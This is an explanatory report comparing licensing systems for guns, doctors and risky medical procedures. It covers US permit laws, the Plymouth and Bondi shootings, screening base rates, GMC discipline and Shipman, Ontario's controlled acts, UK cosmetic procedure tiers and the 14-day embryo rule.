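Most American states require no licence beyond the dealer's background check. Under a permit-to-purchase law, the buyer must apply to a public authority for a permit, often with fingerprints, and show it to the seller before that check. Oregon, Washington and Colorado have passed such laws since 2022.

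| State | Guns covered | What the applicant needs | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | All | Background check; course and shooting test blocked by the court | Not in force before 2028 |
| Washington | All | Background check, fingerprints and safety course | Starts 1 May 2027 |
| Colorado | Many self-loading guns with detachable magazines | Sheriff's approval, safety course and a score of 90% in an exam | Act set a start date of 1 August 2026 |

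Oregon's voters narrowly approved their law, Measure 114, in November 2022, and opponents immediately challenged it. On 3 December 2026 the state's Supreme Court upheld the permit requirement by six votes to one, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon Supreme Court largely upholds voter-approved 2022 gun law* (2026). But the court blocked the safety course and the shooting test because the law did not specify how long the course should last, which guns applicants would use or how examiners would grade them. Legislators can try again with clearer criteria.

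The dissenting judge, Christopher Garrett, also rejected the permit. He argued that a power to disarm people who have proved dangerous does not obviously include a power to make everyone else wait for permission. His objection applies to any licence, but it is stronger when the activity is protected as a constitutional right. The ruling covers only Oregon's constitution. A separate federal challenge is on hold, according to KLCC's *Oregon Supreme Court upholds most of Measure 114 gun law* (2026).

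The delay also let thousands of people buy guns before they needed a permit. Researchers estimated that Oregon saw 63,000 more background checks than normal in the year and a half after the vote, according to KLCC's *Gun sales surged after Oregonians passed new restrictions, study finds* (2026). Any licensing scheme that legislators announce long before it starts risks the same rush.

Washington's permit will cost $126 and last five years, according to The Blaze's *Washington Democrats will make residents PAY and provide fingerprints* (2026), a hostile but detailed account of the procedure. Applicants pay for the safety course separately and get no refund if the state refuses them. Nobody had sued by October 2026, partly because opponents expected to need a plaintiff the law had already affected.

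### May issue and must issue

American lawyers classify licensing laws by how much discretion the laws give officials. Under a "shall-issue" law, officials must grant a licence to anyone who meets the stated conditions. Under a "may-issue" law, they can refuse someone who meets all the conditions, or can decide for themselves whether the person's reason for wanting a licence is strong enough.

New York required applicants for an unrestricted licence to carry a concealed handgun to show "proper cause", which the state's courts interpreted as a special need for self-protection that set them apart from the general public. Living or working in a dangerous area was not enough. In *New York State Rifle and Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the US Supreme Court struck down this requirement by six votes to three. It held that the Constitution protects carrying a handgun in public for self-defence,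 and that ordinary citizens do not have to justify exercising a right. It also held that governments must show that a gun law fits the country's historical tradition of firearm regulation.

The decision endangered similar rules in five other states and Washington, D.C. The Court said that its reasoning did not threaten the shall-issue laws then found in 43 states, many of which require a background check or a safety course, but warned that long waits or very high fees could still make such a law unconstitutional. That warning matters for the newer purchase permits. Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon House passes gun bill bolstering Measure 114* (2026) described a bill that would give officials 60 days to decide instead of 30 and raise the maximum renewal fee from $50 to $110.

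An authority that "must" issue a licence may still have wide discretion if the conditions are vague. Under Britain's Firearms Act, the chief officer "shall" grant one, but only if satisfied that the applicant is fit and has a good reason, and both tests leave plenty of room for judgement. The same ambiguity arose in New York after *Bruen*, when the state dropped its proper cause test but required applicants to show good moral character and list their social media accounts. A federal appeals court let the character test stand but blocked the demand for the accounts. Precise conditions reduce arbitrary refusals, but they also give officials less room to act on a warning sign that the statute doesn't cover.

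### Plymouth and Bondi Beach

On 12 August 2021 Jake Davison, 22, shot dead five people in Plymouth with a shotgun he held legally, and then killed himself. In September 2020 he had assaulted two teenagers in a park, and that December Devon and Cornwall Police took away his gun and certificate. They gave both back in July 2021, about five weeks before the killings.

The review after the seizure failed. The police already had the gun, knew about a recent assault and had identified the attacker, so they needed no new power or better database. Because licensing staff rated the risk too low, the case did not get the senior scrutiny it needed. In 2023 an inquest jury found serious failures in the force's licensing unit, both in the original decision to grant the certificate and in its return.

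Statutory guidance came into force in November 2021, and the Home Office has since tightened it. The police must now carry out a full review after any seizure, and a licensing manager must approve the return of guns to someone with a record of violence. The College of Policing's *Firearms licensing guidance updates* says the police's own professional guidance also addresses the inquest's recommendations. These changes make it harder for one employee to return a gun to a dangerous person through poor judgement, although a manager can make the same mistake.

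The Bondi Beach attack of 14 December 2025 exposed a weakness at a different stage of licensing. Police say a father and son carried out the shooting at a Hanukkah event. Officers killed the father at the scene and charged the son with murder. ASIO, Australia's domestic intelligence agency, had examined the son in 2019 because of his associates but concluded that he posed no ongoing threat. New South Wales issued the father's licence in 2023, and he had six registered guns.

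In the Sydney case, the weak step was the background check, which focused on the applicant and did not routinely use intelligence about the people around him. British guidance tells the police to consider extremist links among people who live with an applicant. But sharing the intelligence might not have changed the outcome, because the agency had looked into the son and cleared him. The known warning in Sydney was weak and six years old, unlike the strong warning that the police misjudged in Plymouth.

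Australian governments responded by changing several parts of the licensing process. The New South Wales law that will reclassify straight-pull guns also provides for two-year licences instead of five-year ones and a limit of four guns per person, or ten for farmers and sport shooters. It ends appeals to the state's civil tribunal against licensing decisions. In January 2026 the federal parliament passed a law that allows background checks to use criminal intelligence and information from ASIO. Governments also promised to speed up work on the national firearms register that they agreed in 2023 to build.

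The shorter licence gives officials more chances to notice a change, and the limit on guns applies whether or not they do. Ending tribunal appeals is harder to justify, because it will make refusals, including mistaken ones, more difficult to overturn without making the original decisions more accurate.

A check on the buyer can also miss the eventual shooter. In October 2026 a teenager killed three students and a teacher at a school in Bend, Oregon. OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court upholds most of Measure 114 gun law* (2026) reports that he used a shotgun his mother had bought and that Measure 114 would not have applied to it.

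### Finding five people among 500,000

After each such attack, people ask why the checks did not identify the killer. Part of the answer is that when killers are rare, even an accurate check flags many more harmless people than killers. Suppose there are 500,000 licence holders, roughly the British number, and five of them will kill someone. Suppose also that a check catches 80% of future killers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Both rates are invented, and generous. The check would stop four of the five killers, but about 5,000 harmless holders would also lose their guns.

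In general, if a share *p* of holders is dangerous, and the check catches a share *s* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the chance that a flagged person is dangerous is

*s · p / (s · p + f · (1 − p))*

In the example, about 0.08% of the people flagged, or one in 1,250, would be killers. Catching all five killers would hardly change that share, because the 5,000 false alarms would remain. For the share to reach one in ten, the check could wrongly flag only about one in 14,000 harmless holders.

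Refusing everyone the check flags would still be worthwhile if one killer did more than 1,250 times as much harm as a refusal does to a harmless person. If society values a life at £2 million and each killer would kill one person, the policy is worthwhile only if a refusal costs a harmless applicant less than £1,600. Someone who shoots clay pigeons twice a year might lose less than that, but a gamekeeper could lose their job. The calculation assumes that a killer who was refused a licence would not find another weapon.

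A second check helps if it uses different evidence. If it performed as well as the first and its errors were independent, it would cut the 5,000 false alarms to 50 while still catching about three of the killers. Real checks are rarely so independent, because the police, referees and doctor may all rely on what the applicant has told them and so miss the same person.

It is also very hard to measure how well such a check works. If a trial included five killers and the check caught four, its true catch rate could plausibly be anything from 28% to more than 99%. Once the authority starts refusing the people the check flags, it can still see the killers the check missed, but it can no longer observe which of the people it refused would have killed with a licensed gun.

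For these reasons, licensing works better when authorities look for behaviour that is more common than murder and serious in itself. Domestic abuse justifies removing a gun even if the abuser would never have fired it, because he can use it to threaten people. Authorities can also respond to a weak warning with something milder than refusal. An extra interview would be a reasonable response to all 5,000 flags in the example, and would inconvenience each person only slightly.

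American courts disagree about how far the state may restrict gun ownership on the basis of group risk alone. In June 2026 Washington's Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold a law that temporarily bars people with repeated drink-driving convictions from having guns. According to The Spokesman-Review's *State can bar those with multiple DUI convictions from obtaining concealed carry*, the majority said the state did not need an "individualized assessment" of each person. The dissenting judges, relying on *Bruen* and *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), objected to disarming people for violence they had not committed. AmmoLand's *Washington Supreme Court Upholds DUI Gun Ban in McLellan v. Brown* (2026) interprets *Rahimi* as requiring proof that a person is currently dangerous. But *Rahimi* only allowed the temporary disarmament of someone whom a court had found to be a credible threat, and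 it did not decide whether legislatures could disarm whole categories of people. If the dissenters' view prevailed, the check in the example could hardly justify disarming anyone by itself, since each person it flags is more than 99.9% likely to be harmless.

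## How doctors are licensed and disciplined

Medical licensing is mainly meant to stop people who would do harm through ignorance, whereas the police who license guns mainly look for people who might hurt someone on purpose. Future doctors therefore face years of tests of knowledge and skill but only a brief check of character.

### How the licence became compulsory

For much of the nineteenth century almost anyone in the United States could work as a doctor, because most states had repealed their early licensing laws or stopped enforcing them. Rival schools of medicine competed for patients, among them the homeopaths and the eclectics, who relied heavily on herbal remedies. In the 1870s states began to pass medical practice acts, which made it an offence to practise without a certificate.

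West Virginia's act of 1882 gave doctors three ways to get a certificate to practise. A doctor could show a diploma from a "reputable" medical college, pass an examination by the state Board of Health, or prove that he had practised in the state for the ten years before March 1881. The last route was grandfathering, much like the exemptions for existing gun owners. Frank Dent had practised only since 1876, and the board rejected his diploma because it did not consider his eclectic college in Cincinnati reputable. He kept practising without a certificate, and a court fined him $50.

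In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), Dent argued before the US Supreme Court that the state had taken away his livelihood without due process of law. The justices disagreed. They reasoned that anyone may need a doctor but few people can judge whether a doctor is competent, so patients must rely on a licence. A state could make its requirements as strict as it liked, provided they suited the profession and applicants could meet them through reasonable study. Dent had also never taken the board's examination, which weakened his case. In 1903 Justice Brewer wrote for the Court that the states' power to license doctors "is not open to question".

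A licence based on a diploma was only as reliable as the college that issued the diploma, and many colleges were businesses that depended on students' fees. Abraham Flexner, an educator working for the Carnegie Foundation, visited all 155 medical schools in the United States and Canada. His report, *Medical Education in the United States and Canada* (1910), described schools with hardly any laboratories and little access to hospital patients. He wanted to cut the number of American schools to 31.

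The United States had about 160 medical schools around 1905 and about 85 by 1920. Flexner's report was only partly responsible, because the American Medical Association was already grading schools and the number had begun to fall before the report came out. State boards enforced his standards by refusing to license graduates of weak schools. The closures also did harm, since they included five of the seven medical schools for Black students.

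### From medical school to state licence

An American applicant now goes through five stages. The first is a medical degree, which usually takes four years after an undergraduate degree. An accrediting body inspects the school, so the state board doesn't have to assess each course itself.

The second is a national examination. Most applicants take the three-step United States Medical Licensing Examination, while osteopathic graduates usually take a parallel one. Step 1 tests the underlying science, Step 2 tests its use with patients, and Step 3, usually taken during residency, tests whether doctors can manage patients without supervision. A Composite Committee approves the examination's objectives, formats and scoring policies, according to minutes of the Arizona Medical Board (2025). The examination once included a day with actors playing patients, but its organisers suspended that part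 in 2020 and then dropped it. Medical schools and hospitals now have to judge how candidates behave with patients.

Residency, the third stage, is paid work in a hospital or clinic under senior doctors. States commonly require one to three years of it for a full licence, and often more for people who studied abroad. Most doctors stay longer, because training in a speciality takes three to seven years. Residents usually hold a restricted training licence. The North Carolina Medical Board's *2025 Annual Report* reports 1,362 new licences for residents and 4,927 for physicians. That year the state introduced a licence for internationally trained physicians who work as employees.

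Boards then check the applicant's character. Applicants disclose convictions and past discipline, most boards take fingerprints, and a federal data bank lists malpractice payments and sanctions in other states. These records help boards assess an experienced doctor who is moving to a new state, but they are much less useful for assessing a new graduate, who has had little chance to accumulate malpractice payments or sanctions.

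Finally, the state board decides whether to grant the licence, which is valid only in that state. An interstate compact, which North Carolina has joined, lets doctors get licences in several states more quickly, but they still need one for each state.

### The British register and revalidation

Britain has one national authority for doctors, the General Medical Council (GMC). Since 2025, students at British medical schools have had to pass a common assessment before they graduate. Graduates then receive provisional registration and work under supervision for a year before they can register fully. The GMC's register is stricter than an ordinary register because the GMC can refuse or remove people.

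Since 2009 a doctor has needed a licence to practise as well as a place on the register. A retired doctor can stay registered without a licence but can't treat patients or write prescriptions. To keep the licence, a doctor must go through revalidation, normally every five years. It relies on annual appraisals that cover training, complaints, serious incidents, and feedback from patients and colleagues. A senior doctor known as a responsible officer, usually at the doctor's main employer, then makes a recommendation to the GMC, which decides whether to revalidate the doctor.

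The justices in *Dent* wrote that a state could set further conditions for staying in practice as medical knowledge advanced. Revalidation is a condition of this kind, but it includes no examination, so it depends on how frank the appraisal is and how much the employer knows. American states mostly renew licences on proof of continuing education and leave any retesting to the specialty boards.

### Why the test works

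An examination is useful only if examiners can tell a good answer from a bad one. West Virginia's legislators could not assume that doctors agreed on this, so they asked for a diploma from a reputable college "in the school of medicine" to which the applicant belonged. A homeopath and a regular physician could both qualify even if they disagreed about nearly every treatment. As laboratory science settled many of those disputes, examiners in different states could set similar questions and expect similar answers. Doctors still disagree about many treatments, but they agree on enough for examiners to test essential knowledge, such as how to recognise a heart attack, and fail candidates who lack it.

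The examiners must also know more than the candidates. A surgeon who has removed hundreds of gallbladders can see that a trainee is about to cut the wrong duct. Examiners find it much harder to judge work that none of them has done before. Medicine mostly avoids this problem because trainees learn procedures that their teachers already perform.

Supervised practice then tests what a written exam misses. A trainee surgeon first watches an operation, then does part of it with the supervisor at the table, and later does all of it with the supervisor nearby. The supervisor sees hundreds of decisions and can step in before a mistake kills anyone. As this evidence builds up, licensing becomes less likely to refuse safe surgeons or admit dangerous ones. Meanwhile, supervision keeps the harm from a poor trainee small. But the method depends on supervisors being willing to fail people they have worked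 beside for years.

### One licence for all of medicine

West Virginia's certificate entitled its holder to practise medicine "in all its departments", and American licences are still almost that broad. No general rule of licensing law stops a dermatologist from attempting brain surgery, but other institutions do.

A doctor's hospital decides which procedures she may perform there, a permission known as privileges. It considers her training, her references and often how many similar operations she has done, and a colleague may watch her first cases. Specialty boards certify doctors who have finished the relevant residency and passed further exams. Certification is legally voluntary, but many hospitals require it. Insurers may also refuse to pay for her work or to insure her against lawsuits over it.

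A broad licence suits a rural doctor who has to treat whatever problems patients have, and it saves legislators from rewriting the law for every new technique. Hospitals can also judge a surgeon's results better than a state board can, and patients can sue a hospital that lets an incompetent surgeon operate. But a hospital may hesitate to restrict a surgeon who brings in a lot of money.

These checks are weakest when a doctor owns the clinic and patients pay in cash, because she doesn't need a hospital's permission and no health insurer reviews the bill. *Advancing Medical Regulation*, an article in the journal of the Federation of State Medical Boards, reports that a working group is preparing guidance on practices that may be under-regulated, including ketamine therapy, intravenous hydration and the prescribing of GLP-1 weight-loss drugs. According to the article, 74% of American physicians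 are employees, so most have an employer who could limit what they do.

### From complaint to removal

Anyone can complain to the GMC about a doctor. Staff first decide whether the complaint, if true, would raise a serious question about the doctor's fitness to practise, and may make limited enquiries before deciding. If it would, they open an investigation and collect medical records, witness statements and expert reports. Two case examiners, one a doctor and one not, then review the evidence. They can close the case, give advice or a warning, agree restrictions with the doctor, or send the case to a tribunal.

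The tribunal decides whether the doctor's fitness to practise is impaired and, if so, what to do. It can impose conditions such as supervision or retraining, suspend the doctor for a fixed period, or remove them from the register (erasure). The doctor can appeal to the courts. The GMC can also appeal if it thinks the decision is too lenient, and it has won about seven in ten of the appeals concluded since it gained that power in 2016.

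Patients may be in danger while a case is under way, so a separate tribunal can restrict or suspend a doctor before the allegations are proved. It must review each order regularly, typically every six months. The General Medical Council's *Concerns about fitness to practise* (2026) gives the figures for each stage.

| Stage, 2025 | Decisions | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Initial assessment | 13,465 | 997 investigated, 291 referred to employers, 12,146 closed, 31 pending |
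| Case examiners | 679 | 184 sent to a tribunal, 60 agreed restrictions, 110 warnings, 16 given advice, 309 closed |
| Interim tribunal | 350 | 55 suspended, 229 given conditions, 66 without an order |
| Full tribunal | 160 | 48 erased, 68 suspended, 7 given conditions, 37 other outcomes |

The rows count decisions made during the year, so they don't follow one group of cases from start to finish. Members of the public made 80% of the complaints and employers made only 190, although employers see far more of a doctor's work. Many employers deal with problems themselves, which the GMC encourages when the problem is not serious enough for an investigation.

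The tribunal erased about one in 8,600 of the 410,566 doctors on the register. Erasures and suspensions together came to about 0.3 per thousand doctors, while the police revoked about three per thousand gun certificates. The comparison is rough, but the gap is not surprising. The police can act on a suspicion about what someone might do, whereas the GMC normally has to prove what a doctor did and has several milder measures to try first.

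Proving a case against a doctor also takes time. The MDU, which defends doctors in these cases, complains that they take close to two years and that 180 have been open for at least three. The Professional Standards Authority's *Monitoring Report* for 2024/25 found that the GMC met all five standards for handling such cases, but also noted a rise in old cases. The government agreed in 2018 to change the law to allow faster investigations, but according to Pulse (2025), it had not yet begun the consultation it had planned for the end of 2025.

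American state boards follow similar steps. North Carolina's board opened a record 3,938 cases in 2025, more than half of which mainly alleged substandard care. Boards also rely on each other. The Texas Medical Board's *TMB Disciplines 33 Physicians at March Meeting* (2025) attributes 12 of the board's 33 orders to peer review or action by another state, and eight to violations of the standard of care.

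Doctors dominate these boards. No American medical board has more public members than professional ones, according to minutes of the Arizona Medical Board (2025), which cite the federation. Doctors are best able to recognise bad medicine, but they may sympathise too readily with a colleague.

### Harold Shipman

Harold Shipman was a general practitioner in Hyde, near Manchester. The Shipman Inquiry (2003) found that he had killed at least 215 patients over 24 years, and later estimates put the number at about 250. He usually killed them by injecting diamorphine, a strong painkiller. No test of competence would have kept him out of medicine. The UK Government's *Learning from tragedy, keeping patients safe* (2007) describes him as a popular, respected doctor who prescribed statins for heart disease before most of his colleagues did.

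The GMC had one early warning about Shipman. In 1976 a court convicted him of illegally obtaining controlled drugs and forging prescriptions to feed his own addiction to pethidine, another painkiller. The NZ Herald reports that George McKeating, a police officer on the case, wanted him struck off because he feared Shipman would accidentally kill a patient. The GMC sent a warning letter and let him keep practising. Nobody suspected murder at the time, and the offences suggested an addict who might recover, though the decision looks terrible in hindsight.

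Later clues pointed more directly to Shipman's killings. Two colleagues saw him use diamorphine for a condition it didn't suit and reported nothing. A doctor from a nearby practice, who countersigned Shipman's cremation forms, eventually noticed how many of his patients were dying. Police looked into the deaths in March 1998 and found nothing wrong, but the Shipman Inquiry's second report concluded that a proper investigation would probably have saved three lives. He was caught only after he forged a victim's will. A jury convicted him of 15 murders in January 2000, and the GMC then removed him from the medical register, according to the Gosport Independent Panel, a later inquiry into hospital deaths.

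Nobody routinely counted how many of each doctor's patients died. Researchers working for the inquiry found that an unusually high share of Shipman's patients had died in the afternoon, when he made home visits. Counting deaths would have helped, but it produces false alarms, as checks on gun owners do. Suppose 25 of a GP's patients would normally die each year, and a GP who is a murderer kills another 15. An alarm set at 40 deaths a year would catch him in about half of all years. If deaths vary only by chance, it would also flag about 100 of every 30,000 innocent doctors each year.

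Adding up four years of deaths and setting the alarm at 140 would catch him about 95% of the time and flag only about three innocent doctors by chance, but by then he would have killed 60 people. These numbers are invented, and real monitoring is harder because deaths don't vary only by chance. A doctor who looks after a nursing home will have a high count every year, so someone has to investigate before acting on the alarm.

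*The path to safer patients*, a BMJ article, notes that Dame Janet Smith, the judge who chaired the inquiry, rejected the idea that better GMC procedures could have prevented the murders. She still criticised the GMC severely, writing that "the old culture of protecting the interests of doctors lingers on" (quoted in The Independent's *Shipman report finds doctors put own interests ahead of patients*). The Health Professions Council's *Report on the 5th Report of the Shipman Inquiry* (2005) cites her finding that administrative staff had closed 65% of complaints in 2003. A high closure rate isn't damning in itself, since the GMC now closes about 90% at the first stage. Her finding that the GMC had no clear test for staff to apply matters more.

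Several of Smith's proposals changed how the GMC disciplines doctors. Since 2008 it has had to prove allegations on the balance of probabilities instead of beyond reasonable doubt. A separate tribunal service has heard cases since 2012, but it remains part of the GMC, and Smith had wanted a wholly independent body. Revalidation also began in 2012, after she criticised an earlier plan as too weak to give any independent assurance. It should help to find doctors whose skills have declined, but Shipman would probably have passed it, because his patients liked him and his medical knowledge was up to date.

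Other changes dealt with Harold Shipman's methods. He had stockpiled diamorphine by collecting prescriptions for patients and taking unused drugs from the homes of patients who had died. Health organisations now have to appoint an officer responsible for controlled drugs, and pharmacists check the identity of health professionals who collect these drugs. Shipman had also certified the deaths of people he had killed, and no other doctor had to look at the certificate if the family chose burial. In 2007 the government proposed that an independent medical examiner should scrutinise every death certificate, but this did not become compulsory in England and Wales until September 2024.

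## How medical procedures are graded by risk

A doctor's licence covers almost all of medicine, so some laws also grade individual procedures. They list the acts that need special authority and control who performs them, where, and under whose supervision.

### Ontario's controlled acts

In the Canadian province of Ontario, anyone may offer many kinds of health care, such as massage or advice on diet. But the province's *Regulated Health Professions Act, 1991* reserves 14 "controlled acts" for people authorized to perform them. These acts include cutting below the dermis (the inner layer of the skin), setting a broken bone, giving an injection, prescribing a drug and delivering a baby.

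Several of the definitions use a physical boundary that is easy to check. For example, anyone may put an instrument into the external ear canal, but pushing it further is a controlled act. Other controlled acts don't involve touching the patient. Telling someone which disease is causing their symptoms is a controlled act if they are likely to rely on the diagnosis, because a wrong one can lead them to skip the treatment they need.

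A separate statute for each profession specifies which of the 14 acts its members may perform, sometimes in a narrower form. Midwives, for example, may conduct only spontaneous, normal vaginal deliveries. *Controlled Acts, Public Domain & Authorized Acts*, a guide from CRTO, the regulator of respiratory therapists, explains that people without this authority need another legal route, such as an exception in the Act. Another route is delegation, in which an authorised professional lets someone else perform the act. A doctor could let a clinic assistant give injections, which saves the doctor time but leaves the patient dependent on the doctor's opinion of an assistant whom no examiner has tested.

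The exceptions allow anyone to give first aid, students to practise under supervision, and people to give injections to members of their own household. A father can therefore give his daughter insulin at home, but he may set her broken arm only as emergency help.

No list can name every dangerous treatment, so section 30 of the Act adds a general rule. It forbids people to treat or advise someone about their health when serious bodily harm is a foreseeable result, unless they are registered professionals working within the scope of their profession. For example, an unlicensed adviser might persuade a man with type 1 diabetes to replace his insulin with a special diet. The adviser has not injected, cut or prescribed anything, so he may not have performed any of the 14 acts, but he could still break section 30. A dentist who told a patient to stop chemotherapy could also break it, because that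 advice is outside the scope of dentistry.

Practitioners can check the list before they act, but it may not cover a new treatment. The harm clause does, although practitioners then have to guess what harm a court will later consider foreseeable. The two work fairly well together because the list covers the common dangers, leaving only unusual cases to the vaguer clause. However, the harm clause exempts prayer, treatment within a household and counselling on emotional or spiritual matters, all of which can do serious harm.

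Ontario has also added some psychotherapy to the list of controlled acts. Legislators voted for the change in 2007, and it took effect on 30 December 2017. It covers only patients with a serious disorder that may seriously impair their judgement or behaviour, so anyone may use a technique with one patient that is a controlled act with another. Legislators left further details, such as which forms of energy count, to regulations. Ontario has amended the main set, the Government of Ontario's *Controlled Acts* (1996), more than two dozen times since 2002, and more than half of those changes came after 2019.

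The Act restricts one treatment even when a doctor provides it. Nobody may provide health care that seeks to change the sexual orientation or gender identity of someone under 18, unless the young person is capable of making the decision and consents. A parent cannot consent for them.

### Red, amber and green in England

In England, someone can lawfully inject filler into an adult's lips after a one-day course. The Health and Care Act 2022 lets ministers require licences for people who perform cosmetic procedures and for their premises. In 2023 the government proposed sorting the procedures into three tiers by complexity, invasiveness and possible complications. The Department of Health and Social Care's *The licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures in England* (2025) confirmed that the government would keep the tiers but had not yet decided which tier each procedure belonged in.

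| Tier | Examples | Who could perform them |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Microneedling, laser hair removal, peels of the outermost skin | Any licensed practitioner who meets the standards |
| Amber | Botox, semi-permanent facial fillers | Qualified healthcare professionals, or other licensed practitioners whom a named healthcare professional oversees |
| Red | Fillers to enlarge the breasts, buttocks or genitals | Qualified healthcare professionals only |

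Local councils would license green and amber procedures. Anyone offering red procedures would have to register with the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health services in England. *Regulating beauty*, a summary by the law firm CMS, also places semi-permanent make-up and light therapy in the green tier. According to Aesthetics Journal's *UK Government Announces New Licensing Scheme to Regulate Cosmetic Procedure*, thread lifts and hair restoration surgery would also need healthcare professionals. Anyone overseeing amber procedures would need an accredited qualification in prescribing, administering and supervising cosmetic procedures. Clyde & Co's *Non-Surgical Cosmetic Procedures* (2026) notes that this would make a former "gold" standard a requirement.

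The amber tier had the least support among consultation respondents. The government had not explained whether a supervisor must be in the building, which matters in an emergency. If filler blocks an artery, the patient may quickly need hyaluronidase, a prescription drug that dissolves the most common type of filler. A supervisor must be nearby to give it at once, and can do little from another town except advise.

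Many respondents argued that proper training would make supervision unnecessary. They have a point, because a procedure's risk depends partly on who performs it. Fillers may look dangerous today partly because people with very little training inject them. If the government required good training and complications became rare, fillers might belong in a lighter tier. So the government can't grade a procedure sensibly until it decides how much training to require.

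About 63% of respondents wanted to restrict high-risk procedures to regulated healthcare professionals. Most aesthetic practitioners, who aren't healthcare professionals and could lose work, disagreed. Self-interest might explain their opposition, but it doesn't easily explain why healthcare professionals supported the restriction. Of those who worked in cosmetics, 92% agreed, as did 94% of those who didn't and so had less to gain. The respondents chose to take part, so these figures don't represent either group as a whole.

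In September 2024 Alice Webb died after a liquid Brazilian butt lift, in which a practitioner injects filler into the buttocks. The government then decided to deal with the most dangerous procedures first. By September 2026 it had still not restricted them. Mondaq's *Aesthetics Regulation* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee called for immediate action that month.

The government published draft regulations the following month. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Restrictions on the performance of high-risk cosmetic and wellbeing procedures in England* (2026) would classify filler injections anywhere except the face as cosmetic surgery. It would also restrict deep chemical peels, intravenous treatments, some laser procedures, permanent facial fillers and treatments that use the patient's own blood. Only doctors could perform the surgical procedures, according to the department's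 *Cosmetic cowboys crackdown continues with new restrictions* (2026). Doctors could also perform the other restricted procedures, along with dentists and any nurses, midwives and pharmacists who have a prescribing qualification.

The boundary between face and body is easy to apply but a poor measure of danger. A small injection into the hand would count as surgery, while one beside the nose would not, even though filler there can block the blood supply to an eye. Some respondents to the earlier consultation had warned about injections near the nose and eyes.

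None of the tiers is in force yet. The Department of Health and Social Care is accepting responses on the high-risk procedures until 13 January 2027, and the government plans to take the regulations to Parliament in spring 2027. The government still promises a separate licensing scheme for Botox, lip filler and other lower-risk treatments.

### Scotland begins with the premises

Scotland already has a statute, the *Non-surgical Procedures and Functions of Medical Reviewers (Scotland) Act 2026*, which makes it an offence to provide listed procedures outside permitted premises or to anyone under 18. Permitted premises include hospitals, pharmacies, GP and dental surgeries, and registered clinics where a doctor, dentist, or prescribing nurse, midwife or pharmacist provides or manages the services. A private home generally does not qualify.

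The Act doesn't yet specify who in a clinic may perform the procedures. Ministers have three years from the start of the premises offence to propose rules on who may perform or supervise them and what training they need, or to explain the delay. The Scottish Parliament passed the Act in March 2026, but under its *Final provisions* (2026) the premises offence can't start before 6 September 2027. England's draft, by contrast, restricts practitioners from the outset.

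The Scottish Parliament's *Specified non-surgical procedures*, a schedule to the Act, shows how a small change can move a treatment into the stricter class. Microneedling, which punctures the skin many times with fine needles, enters that class at a depth of 1.5 millimetres, or at any depth if the needles also deliver radio-frequency energy. A separate Scottish licensing order covers milder procedures, but a procedure it covers moves into the stricter class if the practitioner uses a prescription anaesthetic or works on an intimate area. The intimate-area rule does not apply to laser hair removal.

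Whether the Act applies also depends on the purpose of the procedure. It covers Botox injected to smooth a forehead, but not Botox injected by a doctor to treat migraine. The drug may be equally risky in both cases, but a patient with migraine has more to gain from it and usually already has a health professional assessing them.

Scotland and England have much the same evidence on Botox but have graded it differently. Scotland will confine cosmetic Botox to clinics with a health professional in charge, while England's proposals would let other licensed practitioners inject it with oversight. Some customers will cross a border to avoid a stricter rule. English teenagers reportedly went to Wales for Botox and fillers after England banned both for under-18s in 2021.

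### Licences for work with embryos

The tiers for cosmetic procedures mainly reflect danger to the patient. Embryo research may harm no patient, but many people consider it wrong. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 therefore uses tiers to settle a moral question as well as to protect patients.

UK law bans everyone, however skilled, from placing a human embryo in an animal or keeping one alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Creating embryos outside the body, storing them, and using them in treatment or research are lawful only under a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Creating an embryo without a licence can bring up to two years in prison, and keeping one past the 14-day limit can bring up to ten.

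Each licence covers particular activities at particular premises, which HFEA inspectors visit. It also names a "person responsible" who supervises the work, which makes it harder for a clinic to claim that nobody was in charge if something goes wrong. The person responsible must ensure that the staff are suitable, the equipment and procedures are sound, and everyone follows the licence's conditions.

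Researchers need a licence for each project that uses human embryos, and the licence lasts no more than three years. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority must be satisfied that the project serves a purpose listed in the law, such as understanding infertility or serious disease, and that using embryos is necessary. It examines the reason for the work as well as the researchers' competence, much as the British police ask why someone wants a rifle.

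Parliament can also move a procedure from one class to another. The law used to bar clinics from implanting an embryo that contained mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, from a second woman's egg. In 2015 Parliament allowed the HFEA to license this treatment for women at risk of passing on serious mitochondrial disease. The HFEA approves each case separately. Doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births in 2025.

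### Why fourteen days

The limit came from a committee that the government set up in 1982, four years after the first IVF baby was born. Mary Warnock, a philosopher, chaired it. Its members disagreed about whether an embryo had the moral status of a person, which further evidence could not have settled. In their 1984 report they instead asked how the law should treat embryos.

People deciding when embryo research should stop considered the primitive streak, a groove of cells that appears at about 15 days and marks out the future axis of the body. Before then, the embryo can still split into identical twins, so some people argued that it was not yet a single individual. It also has no nervous system at that stage and cannot feel pain.

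The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested a limit of 17 days, when the nervous system begins to form, while some groups wanted research to stop at around the time an embryo implants in the womb. The committee accepted that there was no single obvious biological cut-off, but it wanted a precise one because the public was unlikely to trust scientists with a vague rule. Three of its sixteen members still opposed all embryo research, and four more objected to creating embryos specially for it.

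The 1990 Act bans keeping an embryo after the primitive streak has appeared. It treats the streak as appearing no later than 14 days after the process of creating the embryo began, not counting any time the embryo was frozen. Warnock later defended the rule on the ground that everyone can count to 14. An inspector can check compliance from laboratory records without arguing about what is visible under a microscope.

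The 14-day limit on embryo research is a compromise that neither side's principles fully support. People who believe an embryo is a person from fertilisation object to research on the first day as much as on the fifteenth. Others think moral status depends on consciousness, which comes much later, so they have no strong reason to stop at 14 days. But the limit let research proceed under rules that most members of Parliament could accept, and the House of Commons voted for embryo research by 364 to 193 in 1990.

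### Pressure to move the limit

For about 25 years the 14-day limit barely affected scientists, because they could not keep embryos alive for anywhere near that long. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York kept some alive for 12 or 13 days, then stopped to comply with the rule. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed longer cultures from its list of forbidden experiments. In November 2024 the HFEA backed an extension to 28 days, which only Parliament can grant.

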